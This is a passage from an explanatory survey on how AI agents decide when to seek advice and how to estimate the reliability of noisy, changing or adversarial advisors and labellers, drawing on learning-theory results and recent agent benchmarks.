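| BaRe-Mem | 76.1 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| Questions on which BaRe-Mem consults | 90 | 83 | 76 | 61 | 21 |

Unweighted advice raised accuracy by only about three points when nobody had tampered with it, and it already lowered accuracy when a quarter of it was misleading. Weighting the advisors by their estimated reliability worked much better, but when all the advice was misleading, the model with weighted advice was almost 12 points less accurate than the model alone. The weights are relative, so the best advisor always keeps its full influence, even if it is right only one time in ten. Comparing the advisors only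 with each other can't reveal that the whole group is worse than no advice. BaRe-Mem also compares the best advisor with the central model, so it mostly stopped consulting the advisors when all their advice was misleading.

The other five central models showed the same pattern. With entirely misleading advice, BaRe-Mem was 13 to 35 points more accurate than the version that always consulted, and 1.5 to 2.8 points more accurate than the central model alone.

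Bad advice hurt some models much more than others. Unweighted and entirely misleading advice lowered Qwen3-14B's score by about 16 points and that of Ministral-8B, a weaker model, by about 41 points, from 58.6% to 18.0%. If these losses stand in for d and r stays at 0.85, the thresholds are about 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.61 for Ministral-8B. Here the weaker model needs the better advisor because it is more easily misled. The rule that stronger agents need better advisors holds only between agents that resist bad advice equally well. Weaker agents tend to gain more from good help, though. In *MECoBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in simulated physical environments, most models did better with a second agent, and weak and middling models improved most.

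On the three easier sets (school mathematics, programming and reading comprehension), BaRe-Mem hardly changed its behaviour. Qwen3-14B consulted on 87% of questions when the advice was untouched and on 85% when all of it was misleading. It had little reason to consult less, because bad advice did little damage on these tasks. Even with unweighted and entirely misleading advice, the model scored 73.2%, compared with 72.9% alone, so d was close to zero and the threshold was too.

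The reliability estimates were too high for the worst advisors, staying at about 20% for those that were almost never right. The regression assumes a fixed amount of random noise in every outcome, so the estimate for an advisor that was always wrong would typically level off near 16% instead of falling to zero. This did little harm here because 20% is still well below the thresholds worked out above. The estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, and mistakes close to the threshold matter little because consulting and not consulting are then about equally accurate. An agent that used a known liar's answers by inverting them would need much better estimates at the low end.

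### How much checking does this take?

BaRe-Mem learns every quantity in its formula, including r and d, from questions with verified outcomes. Without those outcomes, its estimates would stay at their starting values. The datasets supplied the correct answers in the experiments, but few hospitals or offices could do the same.

Feng and colleagues therefore varied the share of questions whose outcomes the system could learn from. With outcomes for about 170 questions, less than 1% of the total, the system was clearly more accurate than with none. Accuracy then rose quickly and levelled off well before the system had every outcome. A hospital that follows up only a small sample of its patients might still learn which advisors to trust.

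The conditions were favourable, though. The researchers had shuffled the questions, so the few with known outcomes resembled the rest. A triage program, by contrast, would have the fewest outcomes for the patients it sent home, the cases where its mistakes matter most. Old outcomes can also mislead if an advisor's quality changes, or if a hostile advisor answers well at first to win trust.

A model's own judgment is a poor substitute for a verified outcome. In another experiment, a lead agent split each research question into parts and used BaRe-Mem to choose a worker for each part. If it rejected the first worker's report, it could try another worker. The lead agent completed 12 to 14 percentage points fewer tasks when it judged the reports itself than when reports were checked against the dataset's correct answers. Choosing workers by their estimated reliability on the current part still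 did better than choosing them by their overall record of successes. When reports weren't checked, this raised the share of parts completed correctly by 1.4 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the lead model.

### Learning when advice is worth its price

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) studies an agent that learns to find objects in BabyAI, a simple grid world, and can call a small language model for advice. Before each call, the system predicts the possible replies and what the agent would do after each one. It then estimates the gain from asking, subtracts a margin for error, and makes the call only if the remainder covers the cost.

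On one task, the agent's average score was 0.093 without advice. When it called the advisor at every step, about 3,400 times over 60 attempts, its score fell to 0.056 because the advisor's mediocre suggestions kept overriding the agent's own choices as it improved. The selective system scored 0.122 with 75 calls. An agent that asked whenever it was uncertain made 557 calls and scored 0.087, slightly worse than never asking.

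This success seems to come much more from making few calls than from choosing the right moments. When the researchers placed the same number of calls at the start of each attempt, the scores were statistically indistinguishable. On a second task, the system still made about 60 calls, although the advice brought no benefit. The error margin was also a compromise. A margin large enough to give a mathematical guarantee exceeded any possible gain, so the system never asked.

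Shihab and colleagues treat asking for advice and acting on it as separate decisions. After a reply arrives, a second check compares the suggested action with the agent's own estimates and can reject it. When the researchers corrupted some replies, the check let through about 47% of the corrupted suggestions and 65% of the correct ones. With half the advice corrupted, switching the check off raised scores slightly because it had been rejecting so much good advice, so a filter for bad advice has to be fairly accurate to be useful.

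Timing mattered much more in *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026). Its controller, ARIA, decides when a cheap model should consult a stronger one during a long task. At each decision point, ARIA checks how far the task has got, whether the latest output contains an error, and whether the cheap model has already had advice, which gives 24 possible combinations. It learns from practice tasks which combinations justify a consultation, scoring each attempt by whether it succeeded, minus a fixed penalty per consultation. These are the results on 50 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with at most four consultations per task.

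| | Consultations per task | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| Consulting at random moments | 2.5 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| Consulting at every opportunity | up to 4 | 34.0% | $21.39 |
| Fixed rule (start, end and when stuck) | 2.8 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| ARIA | 2.8 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Strong model does everything | – | 62.0% | $45.90 |

More than half of ARIA's consultations came just before the cheap model submitted its work. Consulting at every opportunity tends to use up the four consultations before then. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, that approach solved about 55% of the tasks, more than ARIA, at a cost of about $28. Its poor result in the table therefore comes from the limit rather than from the extra advice. But in a test of telephone-company customer service, raising the limit from four to ten lowered the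 success rate. On a third benchmark of varied command-line tasks, ARIA did no better than the fixed rule, perhaps because the tasks had too little in common for it to learn a pattern.

The cheap model often failed to use the advice it received. In 58% of the software repairs that still failed under ARIA, the main cause was that the model had ignored relevant input. This lowers r in the threshold formula, and a low r can make even an excellent advisor not worth consulting.

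Letting the language model coordinating the work decide when to consult worked less well. It consulted only 0.4 times per software task, usually late, and solved 29.3% of the tasks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues similarly found that when questions were ambiguous, models that reasoned more asked fewer clarifying questions, and their answers did not consistently improve.

### When several agents share one person

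So far, the penalty for asking a question has been fixed. When one person supervises several agents, it also depends on which other agents are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a purchase and lack one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. An agent can search old orders for the fact, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

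Each failed search makes it less likely that the fact is there to find, so searching again becomes less worthwhile. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the fact is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, the second has 21% if the first fails, and the third has 14% if both fail. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

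Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that scores each agent separately can always choose the best question for the manager to answer next. The best choice depends on all the waiting questions, because answering one delays the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

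Their model assumes that the manager always answers correctly, no matter how many questions the agent asks. But Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. If a real manager tires of questions in the same way, each unnecessary question takes up time and also makes later answers less reliable, so an agent that counts only the time will ask too often.

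## Can an agent reach the truth by asking more questions or more people?

An agent that doubts an answer can ask again or ask somebody else. Suppose the triage program pages three clinicians about one patient and follows the majority. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five clinicians, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

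Paging one clinician three times brings no such gain if her errors are persistent, because she gives the same answer each time. Paging several clinicians who learned the same outdated rule helps, but less than paging clinicians whose errors are independent. Suppose the rule misleads all of them about one patient in five, and each is independently right about 87.5% of the other patients. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but their majority answer cannot be right more than 80% of the time, however many are paged.

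| Answers | Independent errors | Shared outdated rule | One clinician, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% | 70% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% | 70% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 80.0% | 70% |

Voting also lowers accuracy when most advisors are wrong. If each of three clinicians is right about a certain kind of rash only 40% of the time, a majority of them is right 35% of the time.

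Even when advisors' errors are independent, voting takes many answers if the advisors are weak or the agent needs many correct labels. The number of votes needed grows with 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance that an advisor is right, so advisors who are right 55% of the time must give about 16 times as many answers as those who are right 70% of the time. Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) point out in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* that the number of votes needed per label also rises with the size of the dataset, because every extra label is another chance for a majority to be wrong. For a 99% chance that every label is right, a million labels need about 1.6 times as many votes each as a thousand labels do.

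### Searching with a liar

Repeating every question is a wasteful way to guard against a few wrong answers. The mathematicians Stanisław Ulam and Alfréd Rényi independently proposed a game that shows an agent can do better. A responder thinks of a number between one and a million and answers yes-or-no questions about it, but may lie once. Without lies, 20 questions are enough, since 2^20 is just over a million. A questioner who asked each question twice, and a third time if the answers differed, would need up to 41.

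The best strategy needs only 25, and Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a short proof. To see why 24 are too few, count the possible strings of answers. For any given number, q questions can produce q + 1 different strings, one with no lie and q with a lie in one of the q places. Two numbers must never produce the same string, or the questioner could not tell them apart. There are only 2^q strings, so a search among n numbers requires

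n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

With 24 questions, the left side is 25 million and the right side is about 16.8 million. With 25 questions, the left side is 26 million and the right side is about 33.6 million.

The strategy starts with an ordinary search, asking for each of the number's 20 binary digits. One number then fits all 20 answers, and 20 others each fit all but one. The questioner next asks whether the number is in a group made up of the leading candidate and 11 of the other 20. If the answer is "no", ten candidates remain, and the responder has already used the one allowed lie whichever of them is correct, so four ordinary questions are enough to identify the number. If the answer is "yes", nine candidates are ruled out and the questioner repeats the step with a smaller group. Five extra questions are therefore enough to check all 20 earlier answers.

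Each additional lie requires only a few more questions. The same count gives a minimum of 29 questions for two lies and 33 for three.

People might struggle with a question about 12 scattered numbers, so researchers have since looked for simpler ones. *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017) proves that with three lies, questions about at most four ranges of numbers work as well as arbitrary questions whenever the theoretical minimum is achievable. *On the Rényi–Ulam Game with Restricted Size Queries* (Fraknói, Márton and colleagues, 2021) limits each question to a small set of numbers and determines the number of questions required to within 2ℓ + 1, where ℓ is the number of lies.

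All these strategies need a limit on how many lies the responder can tell, and they work because a lie eventually conflicts with other answers. But a responder who misremembers the number gives consistent answers that lead to the wrong one. Similarly, if a clinician has a mistaken but coherent view of chest pain, asking her more questions would not reveal the mistake.

### Learning a rule from noisy answers

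In active learning, the agent has to learn a general rule rather than one hidden number. Suppose the triage program has to learn the pulse rate above which chest pain counts as urgent. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses a threshold like this to show the advantage of choosing one's questions. To get its error rate down to ε, the program needs on the order of 1/ε labels if patients are chosen at random, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if it uses binary search. For an error rate of 0.1%, that is roughly a thousand labels versus ten. But one wrong answer near the start permanently confines a plain binary search to the wrong half of the scale.

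How much of active learning's advantage remains depends on the kind of error. Under *bounded noise*, each answer's chance of being wrong stays below a fixed limit that is less than one half. Balcan and Hanneke (2011) note in *Robust Interactive Learning* that active learning then needs as few queries as it does without noise, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Near the boundary between two categories, though, real advisors may do little better than guess. Yan and colleagues showed that an agent can then learn from the advisor's refusals to answer, which can take far fewer queries. For example, if pulse rates are scaled from 0 to 1, a clinician might answer with probability Δ at distance Δ from the true threshold, and be right with probability (1 + Δ)/2 when she answers. At a distance of 0.01, she answers one query in a hundred, and 50.5% of her answers are right. The program would need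 about 10,000 answers, and therefore about a million queries, to detect that she is right slightly more often than chance. It needs only about a hundred queries to detect that she answers less often here than further away.

The algorithm of Yan and colleagues queries three evenly spaced points in the interval where the threshold may lie. It compares both the labels and the abstention rates, and discards a quarter of the interval as soon as either comparison is statistically significant. It doesn't need to know in advance how often the advisor errs or abstains. But it asks about the same point many times and assumes that each reply is independently random, so it would fail with a single clinician who has persistent habits. To use it, a hospital would need many clinicians or many nearly identical patients.

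An agent can also decline to learn the hardest cases. Active learners tend to be "noise-seeking", meaning they direct their queries to cases where the answers are closest to random. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) presents a learner that can abstain from predicting, and proves that it abstains only on these cases. This learner needs exponentially fewer labels than one that must predict every case.

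Under *agnostic noise*, a share η of the answers contradicts even the best rule the agent could learn, and the agent can't tell which ones. Balcan and Hanneke prove that getting within ε of the best rule's error rate then takes at least on the order of dη²/ε² queries, where d measures how flexible the agent's possible rules are. For η = 10%, that is about 100d queries to get within one percentage point and 400d to get within half a point. The limit holds even for richer questions, such as showing someone a hundred pictures and asking them to point to one that shows a house. Without noise, halving the error in a threshold search takes only one extra question.

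Choosing which questions to ask still helps, but by a modest factor. Random sampling needs on the order of dη/ε² labels. At 10% noise, careful selection needs about a tenth as many, and this advantage shrinks as the noise grows. For two decades researchers could prove such an advantage only in restricted cases, until *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proved it for every class of rules.

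### The limit on malicious errors

With *malicious noise*, an adversary supplies a share η of the examples and may invent both the case and its label. More data then stops helping at a certain point. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that an agent that wants an error rate of at most ε can tolerate malicious examples only at a rate below

η = ε / (1 + ε).

For an error rate of 10%, this is about 9.1%.

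A simplified version of their proof supposes that only two triage rules are possible, and that they disagree only about diabetic patients with jaw pain, who make up 10% of arrivals. The program receives 1,000 genuine records and 100 from an adversary. About 100 of the genuine records concern the disputed patients and carry the true label. The adversary's 100 records all describe such patients and carry the opposite label. For these patients, the program therefore has about 100 records labeled "urgent" and about 100 labeled "can wait", whichever rule is true. It can only guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of 10%. The tie would remain even with 11 million records in the same proportions.

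Random mislabelling is far less harmful than malicious mislabelling. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many efficient algorithms can still learn to any desired accuracy when labels flip at random at any fixed rate below one half. Overcoming 30% random errors may therefore require only more time and money, whereas 10% malicious errors can make 90% accuracy impossible.

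The argument above assumes that the program gives a fixed answer for the disputed patients. If it tosses a coin for each of them instead, it is wrong about half of them under either rule, for an error rate of 5%. In 1999 Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that no learner can do better than this halved error. With a realistic number of examples, though, they could reduce the error only to six sevenths of the limit for fixed answers, and they had no efficient way to run the method. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives an algorithm that reaches the halved error with a reasonable number of examples. An agent that accepts 10% error can now tolerate almost 16.7% malicious examples, up from 9.1%.

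Blanc also considers an adversary who sees the whole dataset before choosing which tenth of it to alter. The best error rate an agent can then guarantee is 20% with fixed answers and 15% with randomised ones. It falls to 10% if the agent also knows how often each kind of case occurs, for instance from a trustworthy set of unlabelled records. A hospital with unreliable diagnoses but an accurate register of arrivals could use the register for this. Few hospitals would want a program that randomises its answers about patients, but they may not need one. Randomising each answer matters only when a single kind of case, like the jaw-pain patients, makes up a noticeable share of the data. Otherwise the program can fix its random choices in advance with about the same error.

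These limits describe what is possible with unlimited computing power, and fast algorithms often fall well short of them. *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) gives a fast algorithm that comes close. It learns rules that divide cases by a straight line or plane. At each stage it removes outliers and uses only the cases in a narrowing band around its current boundary, which limits the damage false examples elsewhere can do. It tolerates malicious noise within a constant factor of the limit and keeps the exponential saving in labels. The guarantee covers only smooth, single-peaked distributions of cases, such as the bell curve.

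### Why chosen questions are easier to corrupt

An agent that picks its own questions can make a mistake permanent. A standard active learner keeps a list of rules that fit the answers so far, and asks for a label only when those rules disagree about a case. A few false answers early on can remove the true rule from the list. If the remaining rules all make the same mistake about a group of cases, the learner never asks about that group again. An agent that asks for a label on every case avoids this problem as long as false labels make up a shrinking share of the total, because later correct labels then outweigh them.

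Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, found that when corruption is mild, with no more than an eighth of the labels false at each of a series of checkpoints, the learner only has to discard rules more slowly. For the general case, they designed an algorithm that never discards a rule permanently, but adjusts how often it asks according to how much worse each rule seems than the best one. It works without being given the amount of corruption, C, in advance. It uses on the order of C extra labels, and after n cases its error exceeds that of the best rule by about ε + C/n. With 1,000 false labels among 100,000 patients, C/n is one percentage point.

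The adversary in this model is fairly weak, because it decides when to lie before seeing the cases. An adversary that can predict the agent's questions is more dangerous, because it has to falsify fewer answers when the agent asks efficiently. Suppose it can falsify 100 of the labels on 10,000 patient records, or 1%. If the agent asks for the labels of 500 random records, about five will be false. If it instead picks 500 borderline records and the adversary can work out which, all 100 false labels can be among them, making 20% of the agent's labels false.

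*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) presents active learners that still reduce the number of labels needed when an adversary reacts to their questions. The learners also attach certificates to individual predictions. Each certificate guarantees that the prediction is correct as long as the adversary has falsified no more than a stated share of the training data, even if it aimed every falsification at that prediction.

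Suppose the program has 1,000 records, of which up to 20 may be false. It considers every pulse threshold that contradicts at most 20 records. The true threshold must be among them, since it contradicts only the false records. If these thresholds run from 104 to 113, a patient with a pulse of 130 is urgent under all of them, so the program can certify that answer. It can't certify an answer for a patient with a pulse of 108, who is urgent under only some of them. Balcan and colleagues prove that no other method could certify more cases. Earlier certificates were much weaker. They showed only that an attack could not have changed the prediction, so a program that told every patient to wait would have received one every time.

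The guarantee fails if the true rule isn't among those the agent considers, for example because urgency depends on age as well as pulse. Even when an adversary can't force a wrong certified answer, they may still be able to prevent a chosen patient from getting a certified answer at all.

### Estimating each advisor's accuracy without an answer key

An agent with several advisors can do better than give each one an equal vote. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method, an example of *expectation maximisation* (EM), that estimates how accurate each advisor is from their answers alone. *Probabilistic Inference for Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2021) describes how the method alternates between estimating the true answers from the advisors' current accuracy figures and re-estimating those figures from the estimated answers.

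In the table below, five clinicians have judged the same six patients as urgent (U) or able to wait (W).

| Clinician | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | First accuracy estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | U | W | U | W | W | U | 83% | 93% |
| B | U | W | U | W | W | U | 83% | 93% |
| C | W | U | U | W | W | W | 67% | 55% |
| D | U | W | W | U | W | W | 67% | 53% |
| E | W | W | U | W | U | W | 67% | 55% |
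| Majority | U | W | U | W | W | W | | |

The program starts by treating the majority answers as true. A and B match the majority on five patients out of six, and C, D and E on four, so these fractions are the first accuracy estimates. The program then recalculates the odds for each patient, starting from even odds in this example. It multiplies the odds of an answer by 5 for each clinician who gave it and is right five times in six, and by 2 for each who gave it and is right four times in six. For patient 6, A and B answered "urgent" and the other three disagreed, so the odds of "urgent" are 5 × 5 to 2 × 2 × 2, or 25 to 8, which is a 76% chance.

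Next the program recalculates the accuracy figures, using these chances in place of the majority answers. A and B rise to 93%, and the others fall to little better than guessing. The chance that patient 6 is urgent rises to 99%. Further rounds push A and B towards 100% and the others towards 50%, but six patients are far too few to justify such certainty.

This is the "one-coin" version, which uses a single accuracy figure for each clinician. The "two-coin" version has separate figures for urgent and non-urgent patients, so it can allow for a clinician who calls everything urgent. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the most general form often fits small datasets too closely. With five levels of urgency, that form has to estimate 20 numbers for each clinician. The method may also settle on an answer that is better than similar answers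 but not the best overall, according to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018).

A more basic problem is that the method's only evidence is agreement among the advisors. The table would be just as likely if every true answer were the opposite of what the program concluded and each clinician were wrong as often as the program estimated she was right. The program therefore has to assume that its advisors are better than chance on average. It must also assume, as *Snorkel* (2017) states, that their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed.

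Suppose B simply copies A. The table then has four sources of judgement instead of five, and the first-round odds for patient 6 become 5 to 8, a probability of 38%, so the verdict goes back to "can wait". The six columns don't show whether A and B agree because both are good or because one is copying. Three of five raters could exploit this by always agreeing on the same false answers. The method would give them the highest accuracy scores and discount the two honest raters for contradicting them.

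Dawid and Skene's method can fail even when advisors are honest and independent, if their skills differ by topic. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example with two kinds of question and two groups of workers, each expert in one kind and ignorant of the other. Simple majority voting beats the method in that example. A single accuracy figure for each worker doesn't show how their accuracy varies by topic. If most patients have chest pain, cardiologists earn high scores and may then outvote dermatologists on rashes.

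### When most of the crowd is hostile

If reliable advisors are a minority, an agent cannot identify them from the answers alone. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) explain in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that dishonest raters can copy the honest raters' whole pattern of answers but shuffle the items it applies to. Both groups are then equally consistent, so the agent needs a judgement from someone it trusts to tell which group is honest.

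An agent may need only a few expert answers to learn from an unreliable crowd. Suppose 40% of labellers are always right and the other 60% answer however they like. Any answer that more than 60% of the crowd gives must be correct, because at least one perfect labeller must have given it. If neither of the two possible answers passes 60%, the agent asks an expert about that case and dismisses everyone who got it wrong. At most 60% of the original crowd remains, including all of the perfect labellers, who now make up at least two thirds of it. From then on, majority votes are reliable. Awasthi and colleagues prove that one expert answer is enough in this situation, and that in general at most 2/α are needed, where α is the share of perfect labellers. Their algorithm also trains the model while it collects the labels, so the number of answers needed per label doesn't keep rising as it does with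 majority voting.

If at least half the labellers are good but imperfect, an agent can pick them out by comparing labellers with one another, provided there is a clear gap in quality. Suppose good labellers are wrong on at most 5% of cases and bad ones on at least 20%. Two good labellers then disagree on at most 10% of cases, while a good and a bad one disagree on at least 15%. When most of the crowd is hostile, *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends the approach to honest workers who make occasional mistakes. Its method can handle a crowd that is 80% adversarial, using a number of trusted answers that doesn't grow with the dataset.

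Steinhardt and colleagues study how a manager can use people's ratings to find the best items, say the top fifth of a large collection of case reports. Reliable raters may be harsh or lenient as long as they rank items roughly as the manager would. The others may collude, knowing exactly how the reliable raters behave. Each rater sees only a few reports, so the algorithm first estimates which of all the reports each rater would put in the top fifth, looking for estimates in which large groups of raters have the same favourites. Each rater gets the same number of places in the top fifth, so a spammer can't gain influence by giving half the reports full marks. The manager then rates some reports, and the algorithm averages the favourites of the raters who agree best with those ratings.

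The number of ratings each person must supply doesn't depend on how many raters or reports there are, but it can be huge. If 30% of raters are reliable and the tolerance is 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the formulas give about 500 ratings for the manager and 1.9 million for each rater, ignoring constants and logarithms. The researchers show that the manager's number is close to the minimum and suspect that the raters' number is not, so the result is more useful as evidence of what is possible than as a practical method.

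*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) gave this combination of a small trusted dataset and a large untrusted one a name, *semi-verified learning*. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, then worked out exactly how small the honest minority can be. Each reviewer answers r yes-or-no questions, and honest reviewers get each one wrong with probability p. Recovery is possible if the honest share is greater than

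1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

If each reviewer answers ten questions and honest reviewers make no mistakes, the share of honest reviewers must exceed 1 in 1,024, so one in a thousand is enough. If honest reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the share must exceed about 1 in 357. At or below these limits, the adversaries can make the data completely uninformative.

The figure of 1,024 is the number of ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions. To hide the true set of answers, the adversaries would have to make all 1,024 sets equally common. If honest reviewers alone submit the true set more than one time in 1,024, some other set must be rarer than that, and the agent can rule it out. Doing this for every group of ten questions leaves only a few substantially different solutions, and the agent uses the trusted answers to choose between them. But the method needs on the order of n^r reviewers for n questions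 answered r at a time, which is 10^20 reviewers for 100 questions answered ten at a time.

Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager pick reports at random and rate them only after the crowd has finished. If hostile raters knew beforehand which reports the manager would check, they could rate those honestly and lie about the rest.

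## How can an agent learn how far to trust an advisor whose quality changes?

Most of the methods described so far estimate one accuracy figure for each advisor, or one for each kind of question, and assume that it stays the same. BaRe-Mem's estimates, for example, change less as verified outcomes accumulate. This works well if the advisor's accuracy is constant. But if a radiologist tires in the afternoon, or a company replaces the model behind an advisor overnight, the agent's long record no longer reflects the advisor's current accuracy. The agent has to keep updating its estimates while it works, and decide how much weight to give older evidence.

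### Inferring the situation and the advisor together

Asmar and Kochenderfer treat the advisor's quality as a hidden fact about the world, like the opponent's position in their game of tag. The agent assigns a probability to each of several quality levels and revises these probabilities with every suggestion.

For this it needs a model of how an advisor of a given quality behaves. In the *noisy-rational* model, the probability that the advisor suggests an action is proportional to

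exp(λ × value of the action),

where λ is the advisor's quality and an action's value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3.

| Quality λ | Suggests the action worth 5 | Suggests the action worth 4 | Suggests the action worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

An advisor with λ = 0 guesses at random, and one with a high λ almost always names the best action. When λ is above 0, the advisor makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

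The agent in the experiments considers five levels: 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. In one experiment, it initially gives them probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. If it knows the three values and the advisor suggests the worst action, the probability that she is guessing rises from 10% to 58%. If she suggests the best action, that probability only falls to 4%. A bad suggestion is stronger evidence because a good advisor hardly ever makes one, whereas a random advisor often names the right action by luck.

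Usually the agent doesn't know which action is best, so it has to revise its beliefs about the situation and the advisor at the same time. Take the man with chest pain, whom the triage program gives a 30% chance of an emergency. Suppose the clinician is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time), and she answers "urgent". Bayes' rule covers four combinations:

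| | Good clinician | Guessing clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 | 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 |
| No emergency | 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035 | 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 |

The four numbers add up to 0.42, so the chance of an emergency is now 0.21 / 0.42, or 50%. The chance that the clinician is good has fallen from 50% to 40%, because her answer was unlikely given the program's earlier estimates. If a blood test later confirms a heart attack, the chance that she is good rises to 64%. If the test rules one out, it falls to 17%.

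The agent can therefore learn how reliable its advisor is without being told the correct answers, as long as its own observations are sound and bear on the question. For example, a program that is confidently wrong about chest pain will rate every clinician who corrects it as less reliable.

### Advice in a game of tag

In the simplest version of the game, the agent received a suggestion at every step. Each trial lasted until the agent caught its opponent. These were the average rewards per trial.

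| Agent | Poor advisor (λ = 1) | Fair advisor (λ = 2) | Good advisor (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no advice | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Follows every suggestion | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Assumes a good advisor | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 |
| Assumes a poor advisor | −8.0 | −5.7 | −3.9 |
| Learns the advisor's quality | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

The learning agent did about as well as an agent that was given the advisor's true quality from the start. When the advisor was good, it also did better than an agent that obeyed her, because it could combine her suggestions with its own observations.

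Trusting the advisor too much did more harm in RockSample, a simulation in which a rover decides which rocks to collect before it leaves the map. When the advisor was poor, the agent that assumed it was good scored 15.0. That agent would have scored 21.6 with no advice, and the learning agent scored 23.6.

Asmar and Kochenderfer then provided suggestions only when the agent asked for them. In tag, asking takes a turn, so the agent stands still while the opponent keeps moving. With a random advisor, an agent that assumed high quality asked 21.6 questions per trial and scored −15.0, compared with −10.8 for an agent that never asked. The learning agent soon stopped asking the random advisor, averaging 0.33 questions per trial and scoring −11.3. With an excellent advisor (λ = 10), it asked about three questions and scored −7.1, the same score as the agent that assumed high quality.

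It did worse with the poor advisor, asking 5.3 questions per trial and scoring −11.0, slightly worse than never asking. An advisor who is only a little better than chance is probably hard to distinguish from one worth waiting for.

### How quickly should an agent forget?

An agent that assumes its advisor's quality never changes gives an answer from last month as much weight as one from this morning. Suppose a clinician is either good (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time), and 20 of her answers in a row prove correct. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that she is good by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, so odds that start even reach about 127,000 to 1. If she then starts guessing, the agent needs about 23 more verified answers before the odds are even again.

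The remedy is for the program to assume that the advisor may have changed since her last answer. If it allows a 5% chance of a switch before each answer, its confidence that she is good never gets above about 90% between answers, however long her run of successes. Two wrong answers in a row bring it down to 24%. This lets the program react quickly if she has started guessing, but its confidence would fall just as far when a good clinician happens to make two mistakes in a row.

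At every step of the game, Asmar and Kochenderfer's forgetting agent assumes a 5% chance that the advisor has switched to one of the other four quality levels. When the advisor's quality changed between trials, this agent recovered quickly, while the agent that assumed the advisor's quality was fixed kept acting on old beliefs for much longer.

The 5% chance of change per step turned out to be high. Without new suggestions, an agent that was certain its advisor was random would be only 30% sure after 33 steps. An agent that knew nothing would give each of the five quality levels 20%. A trial lasted about 32 steps, so by the next trial the agent had lost most of what it had learned. It kept asking a random advisor for suggestions, 5.75 times per trial instead of 0.33, and its score fell from −11.3 to −12.6. With a 1% chance of change per step, it would still be 73% sure after 33 steps.

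No single rate is right for an advisor who is steady for weeks and then changes in an afternoon. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest tying the chance of a change to identifiable events, such as a new operator or altered hardware. A triage program could keep its beliefs about a clinician during her shift and become less certain of them when someone else takes over.

### Advisors outside the model

None of the five levels is worse than random. If an advisor deliberately recommends bad actions, the closest match is λ = 0, so the agent at best learns to ignore her and can't learn to do the opposite of what she says. Negative levels would fix this for a consistent liar. With λ = −1, she would suggest the three actions in the example with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Negative levels wouldn't help against an advisor who gives good answers until the agent trusts her and then gives bad ones.

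The model also assumes that the advisor's errors are independent from one step to the next and that more serious errors are rarer. A clinician with an outdated rule violates both assumptions. She may make the same serious mistake every time, and if the program shares her rule, it will count each repetition as further evidence of her skill. The formula also assumes that the advisor knows the true state of the world, so it can't distinguish a competent person who lacks a crucial fact from an incompetent one.

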